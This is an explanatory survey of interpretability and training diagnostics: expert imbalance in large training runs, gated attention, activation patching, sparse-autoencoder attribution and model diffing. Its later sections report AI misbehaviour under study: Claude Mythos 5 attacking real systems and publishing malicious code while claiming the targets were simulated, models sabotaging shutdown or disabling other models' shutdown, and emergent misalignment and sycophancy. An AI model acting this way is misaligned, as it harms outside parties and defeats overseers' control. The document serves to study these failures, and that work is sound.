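They could do so many reruns because the model had 12 layers and trained on four processors. NVIDIA had fewer options with the 550-billion-weight model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The loss diverged after about eight trillion tokens, and the team attributed this to a change it had made to save time, adding up the output layer's gradients in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Two auxiliary parts of the network, which predict tokens further ahead, each contribute to that gradient with a weight of only 0.05,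 and the coarser rounding nearly erased their contributions. The loss for one of these parts had started to spike before the main loss did, which fits this explanation. Training recovered after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and restored the old setting.

At about 16 trillion tokens the loss diverged again, and this time NVIDIA never found the cause. When the team checked earlier checkpoints, they found that two measurements had become abnormal well before the loss did. MaxVio in the first mixture-of-experts layer had climbed from 4.8 to about 12, while the median layer stayed at around 1.2, and activations in the early layers had started growing at about 7.5 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* treats the imbalance as correlated with the instability, not as its cause. The engineers avoided the divergence by lowering the learning rate earlier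 than planned, and they shortened the run.

### The 801-30B run

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes this kind of debugging throughout a pre-training project. The model, 801-30B, has 48 layers and about 30 billion weights, of which it uses about three billion for each token. A newly formed team trained it in three months, with two pilot runs that stopped at one and three trillion tokens, then a main run of about 11.8 trillion. AI agents did much of the searching for the causes of problems, using the internal measurements and a shared record of code changes, settings, data changes, test scores and explanations the team had already ruled out.

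In the first pilot, MaxVio fell to low levels in every layer, but the team suspected that the strong balancing penalty was stopping the experts from specialising. In the second pilot, layers 15 and 18 became badly unbalanced and stayed that way, while the aggregate figure for the model remained in its usual range. MaxVio was also high in the last layer, but the team did not count that as a fault on its own, since that layer is closely tied to the model's output.

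Wang and colleagues reported MaxVio as an average across layers, which can easily hide one bad layer. If 47 layers score 0.5 and one scores 14, the average is about 0.8.

Layer 15's score had passed 14 by three trillion tokens. 801-30B uses the architecture of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and chooses eight for each token, so the highest possible score is 128/8 − 1 = 15. A score of 14 means that one expert was among the eight chosen for about 94 per cent of tokens. For comparison, *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) reports averages between about 1 and 2.5 per layer for two common balancing methods in a model with 64 experts, where the maximum is 7.

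To find the cause of the imbalance, the agents searched more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings for changes that matched the curves. They attributed it to a change in the balancing penalty's code, combined with how the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, handled certain groups of weights.

The team then cut the penalty's coefficient from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and the learning rate from 2.7 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and switched the routers' weights from the Muon optimiser to AdamW. For the main run, the team kept these settings but based the penalty on balance across the whole batch instead of within each small part of it, which gives experts more room to specialise. It also exempted the normalisation and bias weights from weight decay, which continually shrinks weights towards zero.

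At three trillion tokens, layer 15's imbalance score was about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the second pilot. By the same calculation as before, its busiest expert was now handling about 38 per cent of tokens. The team had changed several settings at once and also revised the training data, so nobody can say which change helped. *No Second Run* acknowledges this for the settings. The improvement did not last, as the imbalance rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens and then stayed high.

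The team thinks this later rise may have been an early warning, because benchmark gains shrank over the same period and had largely stopped after six trillion tokens. A single run is weak evidence for that, since gains usually shrink as training goes on. But when the team briefly fine-tuned successive checkpoints, scores rose from 65.3 at about 4.1 trillion tokens to 66.8 at 7 trillion, while scores without fine-tuning stayed near 61. The two sets of scores come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that the model was still improving in ways the original tests missed. If so, the plateau that the imbalance seemed to predict was partly a limitation of those tests.

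The team tested one of the changes more directly, in comparison runs during the second pilot. Measuring balance over the whole batch gave an average benchmark score of 48.28 after about 600 billion tokens, and measuring it over small parts of the batch gave 48.52. The team chose the whole-batch version anyway because its internal measurements were steadier. That was reasonable given how close the scores were, but with one run for each setting, the comparison doesn't show that steadier measurements produce a better model.

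The imbalance was one of five problems that the team diagnosed across the project in about a month.

| What looked wrong | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Routing was too even in every layer, or very uneven in a few | Measured balance over the whole batch |
| Weight and gradient sizes followed different trends in different parts of the network | Reassigned some parts between Muon and AdamW |
| Pilot models wrote advertisements | Filtered the training data further |
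| The routers' scores followed abnormal trends | Exempted normalisation and bias weights from weight decay |
| A resumed run read its data in a different order if the number of parallel workers had changed | Restored the original order |

In the team's experience, such diagnoses can take months without the agents and the shared record, but the team did not run a comparison. The average score on 22 benchmarks after one trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The repairs, new data and new settings all contributed to the increase.

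The team could work on layer 15 without knowing which words the overloaded expert handled or what it did with them, because MaxVio is based on token counts. This makes telemetry more dependable than methods that rely on naming features, but it also means that nobody learned why layer 15 failed and layer 14 did not. StepFun learned a little more about its oversized experts. Its analysis in *Step 3.5 Flash* found that very common pairs of tokens could lead an expert to specialise, and that such an expert could keep enlarging its output until it dominated the prediction. This explains why the remedy was to cap the activations feeding the output.

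### Architecture changes credited to interpretability

Engineers can also use what they learn about one network's internals to design the next. Orgad and colleagues write that architectures now improve largely through trial and error, and they hope interpretability will narrow the choices. To judge whether it already has, one has to check if a finding about internals led to a design or only explained one that engineers had already adopted because it worked.

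Elhage and colleagues found a copying mechanism in two-layer transformers, and researchers call the attention head that completes it an induction head. According to Orgad and colleagues, induction heads directly influenced the selective updates in Mamba, a state-space model. Attention lets a transformer look back at every earlier token, whereas a state-space model carries a fixed-size summary, called its state, from one token to the next. Selective updates let Mamba control what it keeps in this state.

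Gu and Dao's paper *Mamba* (2023) uses the behaviour of induction heads as a test. A model that has seen "Harry Potter" once should predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to about a million. It solved the task perfectly, which they credit to its selective updates, which let it remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. A separate task, in which the model has to copy some tokens and skip others, isolates the effect of these updates better. With the rest of Mamba unchanged, accuracy was 99.8 per cent with selective updates and 56.4 per cent with an older kind of state-space layer.

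Interpretability therefore gave Mamba's designers a behaviour to test for. It did not supply the mechanism, because Mamba has no attention heads and has to produce the behaviour in another way. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers do before this kind of copying emerges.

In a standard transformer, the softmax function turns a head's attention scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The total stays the same even when no token is useful to the head, and in that case much of the attention often goes to the first token. Researchers named this pattern an attention sink in 2023.

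One remedy is a learned sink term, which absorbs attention without contributing to the head's output. If three irrelevant tokens all score 0, each normally gets a third of the attention. With a sink term that scores 3, the three tokens together get only about 13 per cent. The other remedy is a gate, which leaves the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The network calculates these numbers from the current token, so it can set them close to 0 when the head's output isn't useful.

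Alibaba's Qwen team found its gate mostly by experiment. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of gating, including gates in five different positions, and kept the one that performed best. A gate placed directly after each head's attention lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761 and nearly eliminated sudden spikes in the loss. The team then examined the attention patterns and found that the first token's share had fallen from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, so the finding about sinks helped to explain a method that already worked.

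The missing attention sink explains only part of the improvement, however. When all the heads shared the same gate values, the first token kept 30 per cent of the attention, yet perplexity still fell to 5.801, about 85 per cent of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that the gate adds between two sets of weights. Without that step, multiplying by the two sets in a row is no more powerful than multiplying by one combined set. They connect the missing sink mainly with better performance on long inputs. After they extended the models' context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ungated one scored 31.7. They offer the link to the missing sink as a hypothesis and say they have no rigorous theory for it.

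StepFun's designers already knew about attention sinks when they chose their architecture, which helped them define the problem and the options. Most of their attention layers cover only the latest 512 tokens, and they recognised that a head might find nothing useful in so short a window. Some earlier models had dealt with this by using learned sink tokens. StepFun compared these with gates in a model with 100 billion weights and based its choice on the results. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives average scores over six benchmarks of 64.4 for the gates and 62.5 for the sink tokens.

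The best example of a finding that led to a design concerns outliers, which are activations far larger than the rest. They increase rounding error when engineers run a model on low-precision numbers to save memory and time. A simple 8-bit scheme has 127 steps on each side of zero, and the largest value sets their width. In the Qwen team's ungated model, the largest activation averaged 1,053 across the layers, so each step would be about 8.3 wide and a value of 3 would round to 0. With the gate, the largest activation averaged 94, so each step would be about 0.74 wide and 3 would become 2.96.

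*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) had already connected outliers with attention heads that learn to do nothing. It proposed two changes that let a head do nothing without needing large values elsewhere in the network: a gate, and a clipped softmax that can give a token exactly zero attention. Qiu and colleagues cite it as the closest earlier work to their own and note that it dealt with encoder models such as BERT, which analyse text instead of continuing it, and aimed mainly to make models work at low precision. The 2023 paper based its changes on an account of what the heads were doing, while Qiu and colleagues arrived at much the same device two years later by comparing variants.

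Later experiments also corrected the earlier account by showing that a network can have an attention sink without very large activations. Placing the gate on the values that attention collects from each token reduced the largest activation to 125, but about 30 per cent of the attention still went to the first token. Outliers and sinks often occur together, but engineers can't assume that removing one will remove the other.

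## Finding the internal cause of an unwanted behaviour

A trained model may flatter its users, ignore an instruction or attack a computer it should have left alone. The cause might be a sentence in the prompt, a feature inside the model or a set of training examples. All three can be causes of the same output, since changing any one of them might have prevented it. Engineers usually start with the prompt because it is the easiest to change, and examine the activations if several explanations remain plausible.

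### The steps of an investigation

1. Reproduce the behaviour by running the same prompt many times, and record how often it occurs.
2. Read the model's written reasoning, then change the prompt one detail at a time and measure the rate again.
3. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
4. Look inside the model for a signal that should differ depending on which explanation is right.
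5. Change that signal and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
6. Run controls, such as an equally large change that should have no effect.

Engineers need many runs to reproduce the behaviour because a single transcript may not show it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking exercises had used a live internet connection to target real people and organisations. UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times across several models, and this happened in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. At that rate, an engineer who ran the exercise five times with that model would have about a 31 per cent chance of not seeing the behaviour at all.

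A reassuring transcript can mislead in the same way. In a different exercise, an Anthropic research model broke into other companies' systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

Engineers can work as far as a list of rival explanations using only text. White-box methods become useful when two explanations predict the same text. For example, a model that writes that a website is part of a simulation may have mistaken the site for a simulated one, or its activations may encode that the site is real while its reasoning supplies an excuse for continuing. The activations might differ between these two cases.

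Examining a model's internals can also suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery, but recommends a purpose-built dataset instead once the researcher knows what to look for. It generally advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and trying complicated ones only after those have failed.

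Simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may explain fewer unwanted behaviours in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators with less to read.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated one behaviour in 2025 without needing to examine the model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the models might have been trying to complete their user's task.

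Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested maths problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The team counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately made that request.

| What the team told the model | Compliance over 1,000 episodes |
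|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

In many of the other 93 per cent of episodes, the model tried to submit answers early or save work rather than sabotage the shutdown. When it disobeyed despite the advance warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

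OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 episodes under each of the last three conditions. A model with no failures in 1,000 episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and a model with none in 500 could have a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

The prompt that raised compliance from 84 to 100 per cent set the priority of the instructions and told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second part after noticing that the model sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which they counted as disobedience. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing a misunderstanding about how to comply.

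A commenter on the post objected that the results don't rule out that a model may conclude that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but obey because an explicit instruction counts for more. This would be worrying because developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable model might discover. The reply was that a reason specific to this task explains all the results, so they aren't evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown, though they don't rule one out.

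Both readings fit the table. The last row doesn't decide between them, because the model had a clear instruction to shut down as well as no task left to protect. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain and considers this test too sensitive to wording to measure it. A probe that distinguished concern for the task from concern for survival could help, but training one would require examples where the engineer already knew which motive was present.

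The finding also applies to a narrow set of conditions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the prompt's wording mattered. But the models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

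Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which models disabled the shutdown of other models. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing any task. Unclear priorities may therefore explain one case of shutdown resistance but not another.

### Activation patching and its pitfalls

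Activation patching changes one thing inside the network and holds the rest constant, as the DeepMind team did with prompts. In the earlier example, an engineer copies an activation from a run on a prompt about Italy's capital into a run on a prompt about France's. Researchers usually call the run that supplies the activation the clean run and the one that receives it the corrupted run. The engineer also needs a score for the answer, commonly the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris", before conversion to probabilities.

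Scores vary between prompts, so engineers put the result on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 3. The effect is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8, so the copied activation moved the score 80% of the way from the France run's to the Italy run's. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully reproduced the clean score. The effect can also be negative or above 1, and the effects of patching different places need not add up to 1.

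The measured effect depends on the choice of score. If Rome and Paris were the only possible answers, the clean, corrupted and patched scores of 4, −1 and 3 would correspond to probabilities for Rome of 98, 27 and 95 per cent. The same patch would then have an effect of 0.96 when calculated from probabilities, compared with 0.8 when calculated from scores. The effect also becomes unreliable if the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they were 4 and 3.5, an incidental change of 0.2 in the patched score would shift the effect by 0.4.

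Engineers can also patch in the other direction, from the France run into the Italy run, to see whether the answer depends on a particular component, but other components may compensate for the change. For example, attention head A might contribute 3 of the Italy run's 4 points, while head B adds 2.5 only when A's contribution is missing. Removing A's contribution then lowers the score only from 4 to 3.5, so A appears to be worth half a point. An engineer can reveal A's full contribution by holding B's output at its original value while removing A's, which lowers the score to 1, but only if they already suspect B.

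Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Google DeepMind lists it among the reasons a nearly complete account of a large network still seems far off, because it prevents causal interventions from giving clean results. The opposite problem occurs when a behaviour needs two components at once. Copying only one of them into the corrupted run may have no effect, even though both are essential.

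Like other interventions, a patch can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. After the copy, one activation carries information about Italy while those for neighbouring tokens still carry information about France. The answer might change because the later layers used the information about Italy, or because the mixture disrupted their usual processing.

A good control is to copy the matching activation from a prompt about Spain. If that raises the score for Madrid, the patched location probably represents the country. If it raises the score for Rome instead, the original patch may only have been suppressing Paris. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by choosing prompts of the same length that differ in only one word. They can also repeat the test on prompts they didn't use to find the location.

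### Searching millions of features for a cause

Testing components one by one is too slow when there are millions of candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) faced this problem at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, because their sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features. Earlier OpenAI work had narrowed the list by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and found features for misaligned characters among those whose activity changed most. But a feature can change a lot in activity without causing a given reply, and the comparison requires a second, closely related model.

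Their alternative uses one model and pairs of replies to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each feature, they estimate how much the loss on a reply would rise if they reset the feature to its average level. A large positive estimate marks a feature that was helping to produce the reply. The estimate at each token is

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

where *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The first bracket measures how sensitive the reply is to the feature, and the second how far the feature is above its usual level. Once the program has the gradient, it can score every feature without running the model again.

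Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average. If the gradient along its direction is −0.2 for the bad reply, resetting the feature to its average would raise that reply's loss by about 0.6, so δ is 0.6. If the gradient for the acceptable reply is 0.1, δ is −0.3. The difference of 0.9 means the feature favours the bad reply over the acceptable one. A feature already at its average would get 0 however large the gradient, because it could have influenced the reply but did not.

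Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these estimates over the tokens of the prompt. Since both replies follow the same prompt, the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The method therefore finds features that are active while the model reads the prompt and that make it favour the bad reply. It would miss a feature that became active only halfway through the reply.

They tried the method on two faulty models. The first had learned during fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information, and had become misaligned in many other ways. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second, and in each case kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

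Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested these features by steering. They suppressed each one in the faulty model, amplified it in a separate model without the fault, and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. For both faults, more of these features changed the behaviour than did so among the top 100 from the older comparison, and the average change was larger. They also plotted the typical effect of steering with random features, a useful control because steering strongly enough with any feature can change a model's replies.

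Of the features the researchers tested, the same one increased both faults the most. Amplifying it in the unaffected models increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and amplifying it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, so they named it the "provocative" feature.

This is good evidence that the feature can produce both faults, and the attribution scores suggest that it contributed to the faulty models' own replies. It is weaker evidence that the two faults share a cause. Pushing a model towards extreme language could make many kinds of reply worse, and a grader would count the results as misaligned in one test and as undesirable validation in the other. Suppressing the feature in each faulty model is the more relevant test of what caused its fault, but the 53 and 40 per cent figures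 come from amplifying it in models without the fault.

The formula is also approximate because it assumes the gradient stays about the same between the feature's current level and its average. Suppose raising a feature from 0 to 1 produces the whole effect and raising it further does nothing. At a level of 3 the gradient is zero, so the feature scores 0, although resetting it would change the reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point to more accurate methods for such cases. Engineers can use steering to catch features that the formula overrates, but they will still miss any underrated feature that didn't reach the top 100.

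### Did Claude Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

Patching works best with short, closely matched prompts, but some of the most serious faults now occur during long tasks. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

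In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic accepted this as what the model believed. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements, and looked for other evidence of whether the model was mistaken or rationalising.

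One of the two white-box tools Anthropic used, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a chosen word in ordinary text. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. The written sentences contained no such hedging. The difference may reflect unstated doubt, but it is small, and because the signal also appears at about one in twelve positions in the matched sentences, it can't show that any particular sentence was insincere.

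The other tool was the activation verbaliser described earlier. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the verbaliser's text indicated that something was real. For example, when the reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, the verbaliser's text described a real page from the payment company Stripe. That might reflect awareness of the live internet, or only that a working payment page had loaded instead of an error. The verbaliser's text also sometimes contains made-up details. Interpreting the 44 cases would require knowing how often the text describes things as real when the question of whether they are real has not come up.

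Anthropic also applied the verbaliser to answers in which the model, questioned partway through the task, insisted that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent), the verbaliser's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic notes an innocent explanation, which is that the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the answer. The company considers its white-box results inconclusive on their own and weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

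Both tools read activations without changing them, so even a clear signal would have shown only that the information was present. To learn what affected the model's actions, Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model from the edit. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

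The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when it was reminded of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. Its own recent activity therefore seems to have helped keep it going, and Anthropic suspects that this momentum also biased how it interpreted new evidence. The reruns show what influenced the model's behaviour more clearly than the white-box results do, but they don't show how those influences work inside the network.

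Anthropic nevertheless trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the reruns or the white-box tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting what the model writes. That experience did not prevent the mistake in the July report. The company also searched the model's training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning but did not find one.

UK AISI's investigation of its own incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from the model's behaviour, reasoning and answers to questions. The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm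 real people, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

### Access for outside investigators

Outside researchers can do this work only to the extent that a company gives them access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate its incidents independently. Anthropic says the access is wide-ranging, includes transcripts and interviews with employees, and initially lasts eight weeks.

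In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire specialises in studying and changing the internals of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

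Goodfire's tools cover much of the procedure described above. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Goodfire's product Silico is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments for a given research goal. It can use probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution, and it returns results that people can inspect. An agent like this could test many more explanations than a human team. Controls would then be more important, because more wrong explanations would pass a test by chance.

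## Comparing model versions and tracing behaviour to training data

If a model starts to misbehave after a round of fine-tuning, its developers usually still have the earlier version and the training data. They can compare the internals of the two versions by model diffing, which can show what changed inside the model but not which training examples caused the change. To look for examples that could have taught the behaviour, they can use training data attribution, though this often doesn't show what the model learned from them.

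### How OpenAI found the persona features

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. When they asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

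Advice on car maintenance doesn't teach anyone to rob banks, so the researchers looked for something else that fine-tuning had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, and worked in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and recorded each feature's average strength.
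2. They ranked the features by how much they had strengthened and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of the replies incoherent.
4. They read the passages on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

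The toxic persona feature ranked tenth in step 2. None of the nine features that had strengthened more made the final list, but the 573rd feature did. The researchers therefore needed steering to find which of the 1,000 features affected misalignment most.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them less so. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more suggestions to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors.

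The researchers propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also strengthens the character's other behaviour. The steering results show that the features can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning worked in exactly this way. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in another model, o3-mini, which gives the explanation some further support. That model received only a score for each answer and no examples of bad advice to copy, which suggests that it already had some representation of bad behaviour.

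In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with published weights. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant, and ranking features only by how much they increased would miss these. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise links misalignment to features for being a helpful assistant.

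### An early warning and a quick repair

The toxic persona feature could also reveal a problem that ordinary tests missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. With 5 per cent bad data, the feature was already substantially stronger, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

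But an engineer can use this as a warning only if they know which feature to watch, and the researchers had found theirs with prompts chosen to bring out a known fault. When the researchers compared the models on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that strengthened most. An engineer would still have to pick these four out of the 100, and steering would be hard to use as a test without knowing which behaviour to measure.

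Reversing the misalignment took little data. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to zero, although a table in the paper gives the number as 200. Either way, that is 2 or 3 per cent of the amount of data that caused the misalignment. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after 35 training steps.

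On a wider set of tests, however, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading and does less to undo what the model learned from the insecure code. Neither repair required access to the model's internals, so a developer could have made either one without finding a persona feature.

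### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Engineers can compare two versions of a model without a sparse autoencoder by subtracting one version's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), led by Julian Minder, did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. They then used these averages to steer the fine-tuned model. They also inserted each average into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced.

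The results often revealed the subject of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from data containing only number sequences. Its ten most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, it turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats.

To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out each model's training objective. With the clues and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general objective in 91 per cent of cases. An agent with no access to the internals did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the specific details largely right for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

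The researchers think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by encoding cake all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along the difference direction with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models and lowered it on ordinary web text in two of them. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agent could no longer reliably identify the objective, though some models also learned the false facts less well.

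Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a company's next release. This result also suggests that testing diffing tools on narrowly trained models makes their task unusually easy. Wang and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own study, in which the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the fault was already known and easy to reproduce.

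### Features that only look new

OpenAI trained its autoencoder before fine-tuning, so the autoencoder could not have learned a feature that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the original and fine-tuned models together. Each feature has one strength for a given input but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. If the direction for the original model has zero length, the feature appears to be new.

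*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many such features aren't new. The standard crosscoder adds a penalty to the loss for each feature, proportional to its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and its direction for the original model should have length 0.2. Setting that length to zero adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the reconstruction error. If the penalty is half the length, this change also lowers the penalty by 0.1. The total loss falls, so training removes the direction even though the original model contains the concept.

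The crosscoder can also use other features to represent the original model's version of a concept. In some cases it learned the same direction twice, as one feature that seemed to exist only in the original model and another that seemed to exist only in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could help rebuild the original model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat version, and most failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no penalty on length, and most of its apparently new features passed.

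They also added features to the original model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model from there. In the improved crosscoder, the half of the selected features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most specific did no better than the rest. Even the improved version can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to appear in new situations. If OpenAI's explanation is right, emergent misalignment may well be an example of an old concept appearing in new situations.

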